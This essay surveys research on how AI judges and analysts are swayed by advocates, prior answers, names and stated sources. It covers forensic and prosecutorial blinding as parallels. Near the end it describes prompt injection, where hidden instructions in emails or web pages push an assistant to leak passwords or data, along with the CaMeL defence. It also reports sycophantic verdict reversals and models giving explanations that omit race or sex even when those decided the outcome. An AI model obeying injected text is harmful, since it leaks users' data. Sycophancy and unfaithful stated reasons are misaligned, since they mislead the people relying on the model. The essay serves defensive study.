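Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much an AI judge's verdict depends on who argues the case. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which at least one human judge had dissented. Four models acting as advocates wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. The researchers then gave the facts and one argument for each side to 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with different settings.

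They assigned advocates to sides at random. If only the merits mattered, every advocate would therefore win about half the time. For a pair of advocates that win m₁ and m₂ of n cases against each other, the researchers defined a judge's persuadability as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

This measure is 0 if the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of cases, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairings, it won between 63% and just over 90%.

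A low score can mean that a judge forms its own verdict or that it decides at random, because both kinds of judge let the two advocates win equally often. To tell them apart, the researchers swapped the order of the two sides. They also had each judge give a verdict without any arguments, then checked how often it changed that verdict after reading one argument for the other side.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate in the most uneven pairing | Verdicts that changed when the sides swapped places | Verdicts that changed after a single opposing argument |
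|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

Swapping the sides changed GPT-5-nano's verdict more often than a coin toss would have. It apparently couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones, which would explain why it looks like the most independent judge in the first column. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seem to have judged independently, but they still sided with the better advocate in almost three-quarters of the most uneven contests.

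That result doesn't show that they judged badly, because the cases had no agreed answer and a judge should be open to a good argument. Suttle (2026) adds in *Judge Dread?* that nobody knows whether human judges would be any harder to persuade. He worries most that people who can afford better advocates, human or AI, would gain an advantage unrelated to the merits of their case. The question is becoming practical, since the American Arbitration Association has launched a service in which an AI leads and a person reviews its output.

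### What could a mediator screen out?

A mediator could remove some persuasive material, most clearly false citations, without changing the substance of a case. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that language models can't reliably judge whether a legal authority is valid and applies to the case, which leaves them vulnerable to misleading citations. A mediator with a good legal database could catch a citation to a case that doesn't exist or that a higher court has overruled.

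The mediator could also block factual claims that come without evidence. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a debate design in which debaters have to support factual claims with something the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or code that runs. This works less well for arguments about what a law means or how much a risk matters, because no document can settle them.

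Eloquence is harder to remove. A neutral model could restate both sides' points in the same plain format, but it might drop a subtle point or strengthen a weak one. The mediator would also need to know how much of an argument's success comes from style, and Suttle and Lillis found only partial answers. They had an advocate compete against itself and gave one version a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. That version won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin, which suggests content matters. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments ranked GPT-4o's as the weakest. The judges were apparently responding to something the graduates didn't value. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so they don't provide a firm standard either.

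A mediator that only removes material can't help a side whose advocate missed its best argument. Supplying the argument might do more good. When Suttle and Lillis gave all the advocates the real lawyers' arguments, the stronger advocates' average advantage shrank for 14 of the 20 judges. The changes were small and none was statistically significant, so most of the imbalance remained.

### Deciding first and seeing the rest later

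Sometimes a decision-maker needs information that might bias it. A fingerprint examiner has to look at a suspect's print to compare it with one from a crime scene. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to a print connected with the Madrid train bombings. An official review found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error, because examiners who had seen Mayfield's print then read matching details into the unclear print from Spain.

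*Sequential Unmasking* (2008), a letter about DNA analysis, proposed controlling the order in which analysts see information. In a later version, called linear sequential unmasking, the examiner works in this order:

1. Examine the evidence from the crime scene alone, and record its features and how certain they are.
2. Look at the suspect's sample and compare the two.
3. Record any change to the original analysis, within limits on what may change.

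The limits on revision matter because without them an examiner could still change the first analysis to fit the suspect. *Biased and Biasing* (Itiel Dror, 2025) extends the idea to detectives and prosecutors, who should begin with the more objective and less biasing evidence. For example, they should watch a security video before reading the eyewitness statements.

Some information should never reach the examiner, even if it is good evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes research in which handwriting experts were more likely to attribute a signature to a suspect if they knew he had confessed. Suppose the confession has a likelihood ratio of 5 and an independent handwriting match has a ratio of 4. A jury that starts at even odds should multiply the two to get odds of 20 to 1, or about a 95% probability of guilt. But if the expert declared a match only because of the confession,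 the match adds no evidence, and the probability should be about 83%. The jury can't tell this from the expert's report, so it counts the confession twice. The court loses no information by keeping the confession from the expert, because the jury can still take it into account later.

Experiments don't always find that blinding helps. Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) compared expert fingerprint examiners with students in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*. They found no effect from hiding case information or redacting irrelevant details. The experts were better than the students at fingerprints but no better at shoe prints. The result may depend on the samples used, and it suggests that laboratories should test a blinding procedure on their own work.

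### Charging suspects without knowing their race

Since January 2025, California law has required prosecutors to review most criminal cases in two stages. They first read the case with direct references to race removed and decide whether it should be charged at all. They then review the full file. If they reverse their initial decision, they must record and explain the change.

The record lets an inspector see how the hidden information changed decisions. If prosecutors often dropped cases against white suspects after reading the full file, but rarely dropped similar cases against Black suspects, the inspector could find the pattern and read the explanations. However, prosecutors choose the specific charges only at the second stage, so they could be biased towards harsher charges for one group without recording a reversal.

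The best evidence on results comes from an earlier trial of the idea. In *Blind Justice*, Alex Chohlas-Wood and colleagues (2021) built software that removed racial clues from police reports and tested it in a large American prosecutor's office. Human readers found it difficult to guess a suspect's race from the edited reports, which kept the other details of the case. The tool didn't substantially change charging rates, but the researchers had found little sign that the office treated suspects differently by race beforehand. The trial therefore shows that prosecutors can work from edited reports, but not how much the procedure would help in an office with a serious bias.

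An operator can use the same two stages with an AI, but the final verdict can depend on whether the AI sees its earlier answer in the second stage. Suttle and Lillis presented an opposing argument to AI judges that had already reached a verdict, either with or without the judge's earlier answer in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55% of cases when it could see its earlier answer and 11% when it couldn't. GPT-5.1 with low reasoning effort did the opposite, changing 6% of its verdicts when it could see the earlier answer and 19% when it couldn't. The researchers attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy.

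It is therefore safer to give the masked file to one fresh copy of the model and the full file to another, then compare their answers. The operator can send a person the cases where the answers differ. A model's stated reason for a change is weaker evidence than a prosecutor's might be, because in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests the models never mentioned race or sex, even when race or sex had reversed the decision. Restoring the hidden details one at a time gives a better idea of which detail mattered.

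### Genes without names

Scientists can use the same comparison to check whether a language model is analysing their data or repeating what it remembers from training. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, developed a procedure for this while looking for genes that new cancer drugs might target:

1. Find the columns of data that contain names the model may know, such as genes or companies.
2. Replace each name with a code, such as "Gene_088", and use the same code everywhere the name appears.
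3. Look for other details that could give the name away, and remove them or make them less precise.
4. Shuffle the rows.
5. Give the coded data to the model in a new session, give the original data to it in another, and compare the answers.
6. Translate the codes back into names.

The third step is often the hardest. For example, the KRAS gene is mutated in so many bowel cancers that its mutation rate alone can identify it.

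For each of four cancers, Cuccarese gave Claude data on 100 genes and asked it to choose and rank the 20 best drug targets using only that data.

| Cancer | Picks that changed, out of 20 | Known drug targets found with codes | Known drug targets found with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 2 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 4 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Bowel cancer | 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
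| Glioblastoma, a brain cancer | 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Replacing gene names with codes changed 16% of the picks on average. In the bowel cancer data, Claude ranked KRAS fifth under its code and first under its name. It justified the higher rank by citing existing drugs that act on KRAS, although the data didn't include them. In glioblastoma, when Claude could see the names, the well-known gene PTEN rose from 15th to 3rd, while the more obscure DPP8 fell from 3rd to 9th despite unusually strong data.

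These results don't show which list is better. Both contained every known target, and they differed only in genes that nobody has yet shown to be good or bad targets. Finding out would take laboratory experiments and eventually drug trials. What the model remembers may also be correct and useful. A scientist who wants the best possible guess would want to know that drugs can act on KRAS. One who plans to combine the ranking with published research would prefer the coded version, because with the named version they could count the same research twice, as the jury did with the confession.

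Known targets are also an imperfect test of a data-driven method. Scientists found many of them by studying famous genes, so a method that scores well on them may still be biased toward famous genes.

The 16% is uncertain too. Cuccarese ran each cancer only once in each condition, and language models can give different answers to the same question, so two runs with coded names might also have disagreed on a few picks. He repeated a similar test five times with about 500 large American companies, asking for the 20 best-value shares, and an average of seven picks changed when he showed the model the companies' stock symbols. Some companies moved in the same direction in most runs, which is better evidence that names matter. But he didn't report how much two coded runs differed, and an operator who uses the method should measure that first.

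Cuccarese suggests blinding a model wherever one would blind a human analyst doing the same task. He warns against it when the task depends on the model's knowledge, as a literature review does, or when the name itself carries information. For example, a drug name ending in "-mab" identifies the drug as a type of antibody.

### Does it matter who said it?

The stated author of a text can change how a model rates it, just as a gene's name can change its rank. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on 24 social, political and health topics. The models' ratings were closely aligned when no source was given. When the researchers attributed the same statements to a Chinese person, all four models gave lower agreement ratings. The effect was especially strong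 in a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

An operator who wants a judgment of the argument alone can remove the author's name. But the source is often evidence of whether a claim is true. A claim about a drug's side effects is more trustworthy when it comes from someone who ran the trial than from someone who sells a rival drug. In law, the source can decide the question, because a rule stated by a country's highest court binds other courts, while the same words in a newspaper column do not. A model that has to apply the law therefore needs the name of the court a passage comes from, but seldom the judge's name or nationality.

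When the source of a text might matter, the operator can have one copy of the model assess the text without knowing the source and another assess it knowing the source. A large difference between the two assessments may be justified, but someone should be able to explain why this source makes this claim more or less believable.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the controls

An AI assistant that can send email or make payments faces a more direct danger from what it reads. In prompt injection, a web page or message contains hidden instructions, such as an order to forward the user's passwords, and the model may follow them. Telling the model to ignore such instructions is no more reliable than telling it to disregard other information.

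In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a system that divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a meeting agenda to the address in Priya's latest email. A planning model sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the agenda. A second model reads the email to find the address, but it can't send anything or add steps to the program. Unlike a jury, which acts on what it has heard, the planning model chooses the actions without reading the risky text.

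An attacker could still write a false address into the email. CaMeL therefore labels every piece of data with its origin, and ordinary software checks each action against rules before carrying it out. A rule might allow the agenda to go to any address but require the user's approval before a bank statement goes to an address taken from an email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that cruder defences miss this kind of attack. If a system allows email without such checks, an injected instruction can still make it send private data in a message that looks normal.

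This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack. But if a web page contains a false claim and the user asks for a summary, CaMeL will pass the claim on, because doing so involves no forbidden action. *Operationalizing CaMeL* objects that the plans use a version of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where data can flow, and recommends a simpler programming language built for security.

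On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel booking, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Part of the loss comes directly from the blinding. If a user says "do everything on the list that Priya emailed me", the planning model can't write the steps because they are in an email it isn't allowed to read. The operator can have the user read the list and approve each item, but someone who has to approve many harmless actions may stop checking them.
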